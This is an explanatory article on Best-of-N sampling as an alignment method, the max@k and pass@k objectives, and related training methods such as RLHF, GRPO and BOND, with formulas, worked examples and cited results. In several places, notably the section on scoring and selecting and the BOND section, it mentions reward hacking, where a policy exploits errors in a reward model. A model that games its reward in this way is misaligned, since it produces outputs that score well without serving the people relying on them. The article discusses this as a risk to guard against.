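# Best-of-N Sampling as an Alignment Method and the max@k Training Objective

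## Background: sampling several answers, scoring them, and the max@k measure

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. A developer runs the same prompt N times, scores the N answers with a second program, and shows the user only the top-scoring one. Max@k is a training objective based on the same idea. The developer trains the model so that the best of k answers scores well, whereas ordinary training aims for a high average score. Both are tools for alignment, which here means getting a model's output to match what people want. Both are also used in programming and mathematics, where people mostly want a correct answer.

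A language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and each token has a probability that depends on the text before it. The product of those probabilities is the probability of the whole answer, so for any prompt x the model defines a probability distribution over answers y, written π(y|x). Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts, call this distribution a policy. The base policy, π₀, is the model before the alignment step. Best-of-N depends entirely on the fact that two answers sampled from the same policy for the same prompt usually differ, sometimes only in wording and sometimes in whether they are right.

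### Scoring and selecting

For qualities that only people can judge, such as whether a summary is any good, the usual scorer is a reward model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built one at OpenAI by showing paid labelers two summaries of the same Reddit post and asking which was better. They took a language model, added an output layer that produces a single number r(x, y), and trained it to predict the labelers' choices through the formula

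$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between two scores appears, so comparisons cannot fix a zero point, and the OpenAI team simply shifted the scores until the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. The labels are noisy as well. Labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. A reward model fitted to judgments like these is an estimate of what people want, and it would be strange if it were never wrong.

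Answers in code and mathematics can be scored more reliably by a verifier, which checks them by, for example, comparing a final number with the known solution or running a program against unit tests (small automatic checks of its output). In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) compare the two common ways of turning test results into a reward: 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, or the share of tests passed. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that checkable rewards do not directly capture helpfulness, safety or tone.

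With a scorer in hand, Best-of-N draws y₁, …, y_N independently from the policy and returns

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r(x, y_i).$$

Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so adding ten to every score does not change the choice, which is convenient when the zero point is arbitrary. Selection cannot make up for a policy that almost never writes a good answer. If a good solution has a one-in-a-million chance per draw, a hundred draws will contain it about once in ten thousand tries. The scorer's mistakes also affect which answer is chosen. Liu and colleagues warn that a larger N makes it easier to find answers that exploit errors in the reward model, a problem called reward hacking or over-optimisation. A higher score is therefore not by itself evidence of a better answer.

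### Training on the same scores

The better-known use of a reward model is to train on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers change the policy's weights, the numerical parameters of the model, so that its answers score higher, and they add a penalty for drifting away from the base policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right],$$

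which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as π puts weight on answers that π₀ rarely gives. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A policy that throws away half of the base policy's probability and rescales the rest sits log 2, or 0.69 nats, from where it started. The full RLHF objective is then

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

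averaged over prompts, with β > 0 setting the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy exploring, so that it does not collapse onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs near those the reward model saw in its own training, which is where its scores deserve most trust.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y|x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

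where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The reason is short. With this π* in place, the objective for any policy π rearranges to β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). Z does not depend on π, so the best anyone can do is bring that last KL to zero, which means π = π*. In words, the optimal policy is the base policy with every answer reweighted by the exponential of its score. Take β = 0.5 and two answers that the base policy gives equally often, one scoring a point higher than the other. The optimal policy gives the better one e² ≈ 7.4 times as often. As β shrinks, the top-scoring answers take over, and as it grows the base policy comes back.

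Best-of-N and RLHF both reweight the base policy, so researchers can compare them by their KL divergence from it. Best-of-N reweights by the rank of each answer's score, while RLHF uses the size of the score. Best-of-N samples exactly from its reweighted distribution by drawing N answers, but RLHF training only approximates π* because the normalizing constant Z is a sum over all possible texts, which nobody can compute.

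The training itself runs on policy gradients. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the weights θ looks awkward, because the weights determine which answers get drawn in the first place. But since ∇π = π ∇log π, it becomes an average over samples:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

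The developer samples some answers, works out for each one the change in weights that would make it more likely, and moves the weights in that direction in proportion to the reward. This estimate is very noisy. If every answer scores between 90 and 100, each update pushes hard towards whatever answer was sampled, even though the useful information is in the small differences between scores. Subtracting a baseline b that does not depend on the answer in question reduces the noise. It leaves the average gradient unchanged because ∇log π averages to zero under π. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, call the number that multiplies ∇log π the advantage, which here is r − b. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. This definition is convenient because training methods for max@k differ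 from ordinary ones mostly in the advantage they use.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 and DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model, takes the baseline from the answers themselves. For each prompt it draws a group of n answers and standardises their rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}.$$

Suppose two answers out of eight are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the prompt contributes no reward signal. Takashiro and colleagues point out that including an answer's own reward in the group mean biases the gradient. Taking the mean over the other answers avoids this. GRPO also clips its updates, so once an answer has become much more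 or less likely than when it was sampled, moving its probability further in the same direction no longer improves the objective.

GRPO is a prominent method in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the reward model used in RLHF with a verifier. Liu and colleagues note that the difficulty in RLHF is noisy feedback, while in RLVR it is that correct answers may be rare. In both settings, GRPO samples many answers per prompt and credits each for its own reward. It uses the group only to reduce the variance of the estimate, and the goal is still a good single answer.

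### pass@k and max@k

A developer who can draw k answers and keep the best has less reason to care about the average one. For right-or-wrong rewards the natural measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent answers is correct. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p on each try,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With p = 0.1, the probability of ten failures in a row is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so pass@10 is about 0.65. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of pass@k over its prompts, and two models with the same average success rate can have different pass@k. For example, a model that always solves half of the prompts and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@10 of 0.5. A model that has a 0.5 chance of solving each prompt also has a pass@1 of 0.5, but its pass@10 is about 0.999.

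Max@k extends the measure to rewards of any size. It is the expected highest reward among k independent answers,

$$\text{max@}k = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_k \sim \pi}\Big[\max_{i \le k} r(x,y_i)\Big],$$

and it equals pass@k when rewards are 0 or 1.

The following example shows how k changes what a good policy looks like. The policy chooses only how often to give a risky answer instead of a safe one. The safe answer always earns a reward of 0.5. The risky answer earns 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise, independently on each draw.

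| k | Always safe | Always risky | Even mixture | Best possible mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.500 (never risky) |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.4375 | 0.547 | 0.550 (40% risky) |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.684 | 0.697 | 0.732 (75% risky) |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.944 | 0.868 | 0.951 (91% risky) |

With one draw, always giving the safe answer is best by a wide margin. With two, the even mixture beats both pure policies. The better of its two answers earns 1 with probability 0.234, 0.5 with probability 0.625 and nothing with probability 0.141, which averages 0.547. Two safe answers earn no more than one, and two gambles can both earn nothing. A pair with one of each is better because it earns at least 0.5 and can still earn 1. But mixing lowers the average reward when only one answer is drawn. The mixture that is best for k = 2 then averages 0.40, and the one that is best for k = 10 averages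 0.27, compared with 0.50 for the policy that never gambles.

That table mixes the effects of variety and appetite for risk. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) isolates risk in a toy problem. The policy draws a number from a bell curve of fixed width, so training moves the centre but never changes the spread of the answers. The reward is the square of the number up to 1, and zero beyond it. As k grows, the best centre moves closer to 1, because more overshoots are tolerable when only the best draw counts.

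Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of variety with a two-option example in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*. One option pays 1 and the other pays 0, and the paying option is the same for every draw in a set. Option A is the paying one with probability 0.75. With a single draw, the best policy always picks A and earns 0.75 on average. With two draws, picking A again gains nothing, and by their formula the best policy picks A three times in four, for an expected maximum reward of 0.8125.

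They also work out the case where the rewards are fixed and known. The objective is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability of choosing the better option, and it is highest at p = 1 for every k. So max@k doesn't favour variety for its own sake, but variety helps when it is unclear which answer will earn the reward. For a checkable mathematics problem, the reward of any given answer is fixed. The uncertainty comes from the model, because one set of weights has to serve many prompts and doesn't determine in advance which approach will work on a hard one.

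### Where the ideas came from

Reranking by a reward model came out of work on summarisation. The earliest paper that Liu and colleagues cite for Best-of-N is by Stiennon and colleagues, whose main result was about training on human feedback. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only on examples. The reward model used for that training can also rank a batch of samples with no further training, so selection and RLHF have been competing uses of the same reward model from the beginning.

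Pass@k started as a yardstick for code. *PythonSaga* (2024), a paper on coding benchmarks, traces it to Kulal and colleagues in 2019, who drew k programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed every test. That gives a high-variance estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead drew n ≥ k programs, counted the c correct ones, and computed

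$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

the chance that k programs picked from the n without replacement include a correct one. They warned against the obvious shortcut of putting c/n into 1 − (1 − p)^k, which comes out too low on average. With 2 correct programs out of 20, the shortcut puts pass@10 at 0.65 and the unbiased formula at 0.76.

Training on the expected maximum has a separate origin, in work on exploration. In a 2022 preprint, Koyamada and colleagues let an agent return to an earlier state and try again, and scored the resulting tree of attempts by its best branch. They wanted the agent to try unfamiliar actions without a bonus for novelty. Nishimori and colleagues, whose paper grew out of that preprint, say it came before the max@k work on language models. Walder and Karkhanis, at Google DeepMind, also credit the preprint, including its unbiased policy gradient for the expected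 maximum. Their paper and one by Bagirov and colleagues brought the objective to language models with better estimators of its gradient.

Because of this history, max@k has two justifications that are easy to confuse. A developer may train on max@k because users will get the best of several answers. A developer who ultimately wants only one good answer may also use it temporarily, so that training finds solutions it would otherwise miss. Evidence for one justification doesn't necessarily support the other.

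Researchers disagree about where selection belongs and hold four views. The first is to rely on selection alone, leaving the weights unchanged and generating N answers for every request. The second is to train the policy until a single answer from it is distributed like the output of Best-of-N. The third is to train with max@k as the objective, so that the policy does best when someone draws several answers and keeps one. The fourth is to train for the single answer with ordinary RLHF or RLVR and treat any later selection as a bonus.

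## View one: select among samples and leave the model unchanged

One argument for selection alone is that a developer only needs to sample from the model and score the outputs. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) points out that outsiders cannot fine-tune a model whose weights are private, as those of many leading models are. Best-of-N works through the same interface that any paying customer uses. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) adds that a trained policy needs retraining whenever people's preferences change, whereas Best-of-N only needs a new reward model. A company could use one set of weights to serve a customer who wants brief answers and another who wants thorough ones, with a different scorer for each.

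Even small values of N help. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes a significant increase in human preference from choosing the best of four answers. However, the model must generate N answers for every request instead of one.

Best-of-N is also unusually easy to analyse. A few lines of calculus give the distribution of its output, how far that distribution is from the base policy's, and how often its output beats the base policy's, none of which can be calculated in advance for a training run.

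### The distribution of the selected answer

For a fixed prompt x, let F be the cumulative distribution function of the base policy's rewards, so F(s) is the fraction of its answers that score s or less. An answer y has percentile rank u = F(r(x, y)), so u = 0.9 means that y scores at least as well as 90% of the base policy's answers.

Suppose that no two answers share a score and that each single answer has a negligible probability. Then the rank of a random answer from the base policy is uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the rewards look like. The selected answer ranks below u only if all N draws rank below u, and the probability of that is u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the selected answer's rank, N u^(N−1), and therefore

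$$\pi_N(y|x) = N\, F\big(r(x,y)\big)^{N-1}\, \pi_0(y|x).$$

With N = 4, the very best answers become four times as likely as under the base policy, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as likely, and a median answer becomes half as likely. An answer from the bottom quarter of the base policy's output is selected only 0.4% of the time (0.25⁴).

Since F never exceeds 1, no answer can become more than N times as likely as it was under the base policy. This bound is useful for safety. If the base policy gives a certain kind of dangerous answer once in a million requests, the best of 16 gives it at most 16 times in a million, even if the reward model gives it the highest score. RLHF has no such guarantee, because training only approximates its target.

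### Win rate and distance from the base policy

An answer's rank is also its probability of beating a fresh answer from the base policy. The win rate of Best-of-N over the base policy is therefore the average rank of the selected answer:

$$\int_0^1 u \cdot N u^{N-1}\, du = \frac{N}{N+1}.$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives an argument that needs no calculus. Of N + 1 answers drawn from the base policy, N go to Best-of-N and one goes to the opponent. Each answer is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent has the best one with probability 1/(N + 1).

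The KL divergence takes one more step. The log of the reweighting factor is log N + (N − 1) log u, and the average of log u over selected answers is −1/N. So

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi_0) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Neither formula mentions the prompt, the model or the reward model. They give the same numbers everywhere:

| N | Win rate over the base policy | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
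| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 2.50 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 3.17 |

Returns diminish quickly because a new draw matters only if it beats every earlier one. The fifth draw does so one time in five, and the 65th one time in 65. Going from one answer to four adds 30 percentage points of win rate, while going from 16 to 64 adds only about four. But the KL divergence keeps growing, by close to 0.69 nats per doubling for large N.

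A win rate's growth must eventually slow because it cannot exceed 1, but the reward scores also rise more slowly as N grows. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best of 4 answers is on average 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.8 and the best of 64 is only 2.3. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) reviews earlier findings that reward rises with the square root of the KL divergence under both reinforcement learning and Best-of-N, and that this rate is a theoretical upper limit. Rewards with a heavier tail than a bell curve can exceed it. The KL divergence of Best-of-N grows roughly like log N, so under that limit the reward grows no faster than the square root of log N.

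### When the same answer comes up twice

For years researchers quoted the KL formula as an exact result. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. The derivation assumed that each answer has negligible probability, and a language model has answers that it gives often. If scores are distinct but answers can have any probability, the correct expression is

$$\pi_N(y|x) = F(y)^N - F_-(y)^N,$$

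where F(y) is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than y, and F₋(y) is the share that score strictly lower.

Their example has only two possible answers, equally likely under the base policy, with rewards 0 and 1. Best-of-N returns the worse answer only if all N draws are bad, which has probability 2^(−N), so as N grows it almost always returns the better one. The true KL divergence therefore levels off at log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps rising, reaching 3.17 nats at N = 64. The win rate levels off at 0.75, because the base policy also gives the better answer half the time and a tie counts as half a win. So N/(N+1) is also only an upper bound on the win rate.

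How much this matters depends on the prompt. If no answer has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the KL formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ and the win-rate formula by at most (N − 1)δ/2. For an essay-length reply, δ is tiny. Even if it were one in a million, the KL error for N = 16 would be below 0.0005 nats. But δ can be large for a question like "What is the capital of France?" Beirami and colleagues tested prompts of this kind on Gemma 9B, a small Google model, and found that the KL formula was well above the true value even at N of about 20. They propose a better estimate that uses the base policy's probability for the answer Best-of-N returned, and it was close to the exact value in their tests.

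Because of this error, studies that plotted measured win rates against the formula overstated how far Best-of-N moves from the base policy. Its true trade-off between win rate and distance is therefore at least as good as the published one. Best-of-N still helps little on a prompt with one dominant answer, because most samples give that answer.

### How close selection comes to the best possible policy

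A policy that moves far enough from the base policy can reach almost any win rate, so the useful comparison is between policies at the same KL divergence. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derived the highest win rate that any policy can reach at a given distance. Win rate is average rank, so their problem is the RLHF problem with each answer's rank in place of its score. It has the same kind of exact solution:

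$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\, \exp\big(c\, F(r(x,y))\big),$$

with c set by the KL budget. Best-of-N multiplies the base policy by a power of F, and the optimum multiplies it by an exponential of F. These turn out to be nearly the same thing. At 0.19 nats, where Best-of-N with N = 2 wins 66.7% of the time, the optimum wins 67.6%. At the KL divergence of N = 4, the figures are 80.0% and 80.4%, and by N = 16 the gap is about a hundredth of a point. N = 2 is the worst case. No training method, however clever, can beat Best-of-N by as much as one percentage point of win rate at the same distance from the base policy.

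The result is easier to understand if we rewrite the reweighting factor N F^(N−1) as N exp((N − 1) log F), which is exactly the RLHF solution for the reward log F with β = 1/(N − 1). Gui and colleagues therefore describe Best-of-N as RLHF with a transformed reward.

Making the number of draws random can get even closer to the optimum. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses Best-of-Poisson, where the number of draws follows a Poisson distribution. The reweighting factor then contains an exponential of the rank, as the optimum does, and the paper finds the remaining gap in KL divergence negligible.

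Some selection rules win less often than Best-of-N at the same distance from the base policy. Beirami and colleagues compare it with "rewind-and-repeat", which keeps drawing until an answer passes a fixed score. If a fraction w of the base policy's answers pass, rewind-and-repeat needs 1/w draws on average, wins 1 − w/2 of the time and is log(1/w) nats from the base policy. At 0.64 nats, the distance of Best-of-4, it wins 73.5% of the time instead of 80%. But with a threshold that only the top quarter of answers pass, it also averages four draws and wins 87.5% of the time, at 1.39 nats. The threshold is therefore the better rule for a developer who cares only about the win rate per answer generated. Best-of-N is near-optimal in distance from the base policy, which is an advantage only for developers who want to limit that distance.

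Distance usually matters because a small KL divergence should leave the model's other abilities and habits alone. Gui and colleagues doubt this. Policies at the same KL divergence can behave very differently, and in their experiments the estimated KL did not reflect large changes in response length. They consider it an advantage of Best-of-N that nobody has to estimate the KL divergence. The choice of N limits the divergence in advance, and there is no optimiser that could exploit errors in an estimate.

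### The link to the RLHF optimum

Win rate counts a narrow win the same as a large one. Gui and colleagues accept that it is the wrong measure when rewards have a meaningful scale. If the goal is to maximize average reward, the RLHF optimum π* is by definition the best policy at its KL divergence, and Best-of-N can at most match it.

An exact match is rare. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for continuous rewards the two policies coincide only if

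$$F(s) = \exp\left(\frac{s-b}{\beta(N-1)}\right) \quad \text{for } s \le b,$$

so that scores have a hard ceiling b, crowd together just beneath it and thin out exponentially further down. Real reward models have no particular reason to produce scores like that.

An approximate match is much easier to get. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, consider answers of m tokens and allow a KL divergence of δ nats per token. They set N = exp(mδ), which keeps Best-of-N within the same total budget as the RLHF optimum, and prove that

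$$\lim_{m \to \infty} \frac{1}{m}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi^*) = 0.$$

The proof has two parts. First, any policy that stays within the budget and earns nearly as much reward as π* must be close to π* in KL divergence. Second, as answers get longer, the mix of tokens in the selected answer converges to the mix that π* produces, so the rewards per token also converge.

This theorem makes the strong assumptions that the model picks every token independently from one fixed distribution and that the reward is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar relax the first by letting each token depend on a limited stretch of the preceding text, with a reward that adds up over neighbouring stretches. The required N remains a problem. At a modest 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token answer needs about 22,000 samples, and a 500-token answer needs more than 10²¹. Also, because the gap is divided by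 m, the total gap may keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than the answer. So the theorem is better read as an explanation of why the two methods resemble each other than as a guarantee for best-of-16 sampling.

The numerical evidence is more encouraging for practical sizes. Yang and colleagues generated random base policies and rewards over more than 1,000 possible answers, and the KL divergence between Best-of-N and the RLHF optimum with the same budget stayed below 0.01 nats for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible answers, it stayed below 0.5 nats. Faria and Smith give a rough conversion between N and β for normally distributed rewards. By their formula, Best-of-16 resembles RLHF with β at about 0.62 standard deviations of the reward, and Best-of-64 resembles RLHF with β at about 0.45. Raising N therefore changes which RLHF policy Best-of-N approximates instead of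 bringing the output closer to one fixed ideal policy, which is partly why a large N can do harm when the reward is wrong.

The comparisons above assume a perfect RLHF optimum, which no training run reaches. In a molecule-generation experiment in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026), a trained model got roughly halfway from the original distribution to the exact exponential reweighting it was meant to reproduce. At the stronger settings, Best-of-N from the original model gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence, though it required N times as much sampling. The experiment used molecules rather than chat replies, but selection can also beat training for chat replies in practice, even where the theory puts training slightly ahead.

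### What the results take for granted

Every win rate so far is measured with the same score that selected the answers, but users judge by something else. If a scorer's rankings were unrelated to true quality, Best-of-N would still drift from the base policy by exactly the amounts in the table, but users would prefer its answers only half the time. If score and quality were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, the gain in quality would be half the gain in score, with each measured in standard deviations. Real reward models can be less reliable than this at the top of their range, where sampling with a large N turns up answers whose scores are too high.

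Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure a reward model's error by how often it disagrees with true preferences on two typical answers from the base policy. If that error is small, Best-of-N with a well-chosen N reaches the best win rate that any method could guarantee from sampling and scoring alone. Huang and colleagues had earlier found Best-of-N suboptimal, but they measured performance by average true reward and the reward model's error by the squared error of its scores. Sriraman and Block reply that when people only compare answers in pairs, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists. That seems right for open-ended conversation, but less so where a score counts something real. Their result also depends on tuning N, because quality can fall if N is too high.

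Average accuracy can be misleading about whether a scorer is good enough. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) argues that selection depends on ranking answers to the same prompt. A language model used as a judge may agree well with human ratings across a whole dataset because it can tell easy prompts from hard ones, but that ability doesn't help it choose among four answers to one prompt.

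The formulas also assume independent draws. Separate samples from the same model, with the same prompt and settings, are independent, but samples that reuse parts of earlier answers are not. If 16 candidates are really four different answers with four near-copies of each, the win rate is about 0.80, as for N = 4, instead of 0.94. However, *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) finds that Best-of-N benefits from deliberately varied samples, and contrasts it with majority voting, which returns the most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. With enough samples, a majority vote is almost always wrong, while Best-of-10 with a reliable verifier is right 97% of the time.

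Best-of-N also assumes that the base policy writes good answers reasonably often. A 94% win rate over a poor policy may still mean poor answers, because it measures improvement only relative to that policy. Sriraman and Block find that N must be very large when the base policy puts much less weight on high-reward answers than the target policy does. Because the draws are independent, the hundredth is no more likely to succeed than the first. Faria and Smith's own method addresses this by keeping the beginning of an earlier answer, regenerating the rest and using the change in reward to decide whether to accept the result. It leaves the weights unchanged, but the draws are no longer independent, so the simple formulas for win rate and KL divergence don't apply.

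## View two: train a single answer to match the best of N

Best-of-N generates N answers for every request. Best-of-N distillation moves the extra computation into training, where the developer draws and scores many answers and adjusts the weights to match the winners. If the trained model matched Best-of-N perfectly for N = 16, its single answer would beat one from the base policy 94% of the time. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, relate the idea to iterated amplification, an older proposal in which a system repeatedly uses extra computation to produce better outputs and then learns to produce them directly. Whether distillation saves computation overall depends on how many requests the trained model serves.

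### Fine-tuning on the selected answers

The simplest version is ordinary supervised training. For each prompt the developer draws N answers, keeps the top-scoring one, and trains the policy to make it more likely, as if a person had written it. Dong and colleagues proposed this in 2023, as did the team behind Meta's Llama 2. It amounts to minimising what researchers call the forward KL divergence,

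$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_N}\big[\log \pi_N(y|x) - \log \pi(y|x)\big].$$

Only the second term depends on π, so lowering the divergence means raising the probability of the winners. With enough data and a model that could represent any distribution, the policy would end up equal to π_N.

The forward KL becomes a problem when the model can't represent the target. It is an average over winners, so it is large when the policy misses an answer that Best-of-N would return, but it hardly grows when the policy also gives answers that Best-of-N would reject. It also doesn't use the losing answers, which show what to avoid.

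In the gambling example from the background section, a safe answer earns 0.5 and a risky one earns 1 a quarter of the time. Suppose the base policy gambles half the time, which earns 0.375 on average. Best-of-4 then averages 0.697, and 43% of its winners are gambles, nearly all of them successful. A policy fine-tuned on those winners learns to gamble 43% of the time, but the training doesn't change the odds, so its gambles still fail three times in four. It averages 0.392, barely more than the base policy and less than the 0.5 it would get from always playing safe.

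Real models do better than this because they can learn some features of a good answer. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Seamus, Raman and colleagues) is a theoretical comparison of fine-tuning on good answers with training a reward model for Best-of-N, on a toy task of generating strings of bits. If the model being trained can represent the right solution, fine-tuning does better because longer answers slow its learning less. If it can't, the better method depends on how that assumption fails.

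The plain method has done poorly in practice. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) tried it on a small model that writes film reviews, with positive sentiment as the reward, and could not get a good trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

### BOND: matching the distribution from both sides

Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from the formula for the Best-of-N distribution. The only new number it requires for each answer is the answer's rank F among the base policy's answers, apart from a correction for repeated answers that they found made little difference in practice.

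They estimate the rank by drawing some answers from the base policy for the same prompt and finding the fraction that score no higher. Sixteen draws were enough in their first experiments, and a separate network trained to predict ranks did about as well. Errors in the estimate matter more as N grows, because the formula raises the rank to the power N − 1. At N = 16, if an answer's true rank is 0.90 and the estimate is 0.95, the answer gets 2.25 times the weight it should.

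With ranks in hand, the developer can also minimise the backward KL divergence, KL(π‖π_N), which averages over the policy's own answers. Leaving out the correction for repeats, its gradient is

$$-(N-1)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\left(\log F(r(x,y)) - \frac{1}{N-1}\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right)\right].$$

As expected from the link between Best-of-N and RLHF, this is the usual policy gradient with log F as the reward, so a laboratory can run it with its existing software.

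Because the reward is the logarithm of an answer's percentile, moving an answer from the 1st percentile to the 10th raises its reward by 2.3, while moving one from the 90th to the 99th raises it by less than 0.1. Training therefore removes bad answers first and does little to improve good ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the method more resistant to reward hacking than standard RLHF, but their experiments do not test this directly.

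The gambling policy shows the difference between the two KL directions. Failed gambles make up only 2% of the answers Best-of-4 returns, so the backward KL is large for any policy that fails often. Minimising the backward KL gives a policy that gambles 12% of the time and earns 0.471, compared with 0.392 for fine-tuning on winners.

But the backward KL has a weakness of its own. A policy can make it small by settling on a few answers that Best-of-N likes and ignoring the rest. BOND therefore minimises a weighted mixture of the two, known as a Jeffreys divergence:

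$$J_w(\pi \,\|\, \pi_N) = (1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi) + w\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_N).$$

Sessa and colleagues tested w = 0, 0.5 and 1 by training T5, an older Google language model, to summarise news articles from the XSum dataset. Their reward model checks whether the article supports the summary. For N = 4, 8 and 16, the equal mixture (w = 0.5) reduced both divergences. It also raised the rank of the policy's answers about as much as the backward KL alone did, and more than the forward KL alone did.

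### J-BOND and the moving anchor

A large N is awkward to distil directly because each winner requires N samples and errors in the ranks grow with the exponent. BOND instead repeats the distillation with a small N. Taking the best of N changes the distribution function of the scores from F to F^N, so taking the best of N such winners gives F^(N²), and M rounds are equivalent to Best-of-N^M. Ten rounds of Best-of-2 would be equivalent to Best-of-1,024, but each round would need only two candidates per winner.

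On XSum, the rewards of runs with a fixed N levelled off, and they did so sooner when N was smaller. The repeated version kept improving with only two or four candidates, and its trade-off between reward and KL divergence was about the same.

J-BOND is the version that Sessa and colleagues recommend for real use. It maintains an anchor, a copy of the policy that lags behind it, and tries to make the policy match the best of two answers from the anchor. Each training step goes as follows:

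1. For every prompt, draw one answer from the policy and two from the anchor, and score all three.
2. Make the better of the two anchor answers more likely. This is the forward part.
3. If the policy's own answer scores below both anchor answers, give it a reward of −log 16, about −2.77, and otherwise give it zero. This is the backward part, combined with a penalty for moving away from the anchor.
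4. Move the anchor's weights a small fraction of the way towards the policy's, 2% in the main experiment.

The constant replaces log F because two samples are too few to estimate a rank. An answer at the anchor's median scores below both samples a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(log 16)/4 = log 0.5, exactly the value of log F at the median. The match is also close at the 10th percentile (−2.25 against −2.30). It fails at the 1st percentile, where the average reward is −2.72 instead of −4.61, so J-BOND penalizes terrible answers less than the theory prescribes.

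Updating the anchor gradually also matters. On Gemma 7B, an open-weight Google model, replacing the anchor outright every 50 steps gave the same rise in reward but a larger KL divergence from the base policy.

The main experiment compared J-BOND with standard RLHF on Gemma 7B, using conversational prompts and a large reward model. The RLHF runs used REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with two answers per prompt and four settings of β between 0.001 and 1. J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given KL divergence than all four. Sessa and colleagues then took the best checkpoint of each method and tested it further:

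| Test | Standard RLHF | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| Against Mistral 7B v1 (scale −1.5 to 1.5) | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Against Mistral 7B v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Against Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science (%) | 26.6 | 31.2 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | 45.4 | 54.2 |
| MATH, competition problems (%) | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| Big-Bench Hard, mixed reasoning (%) | 53.3 | 54.1 |

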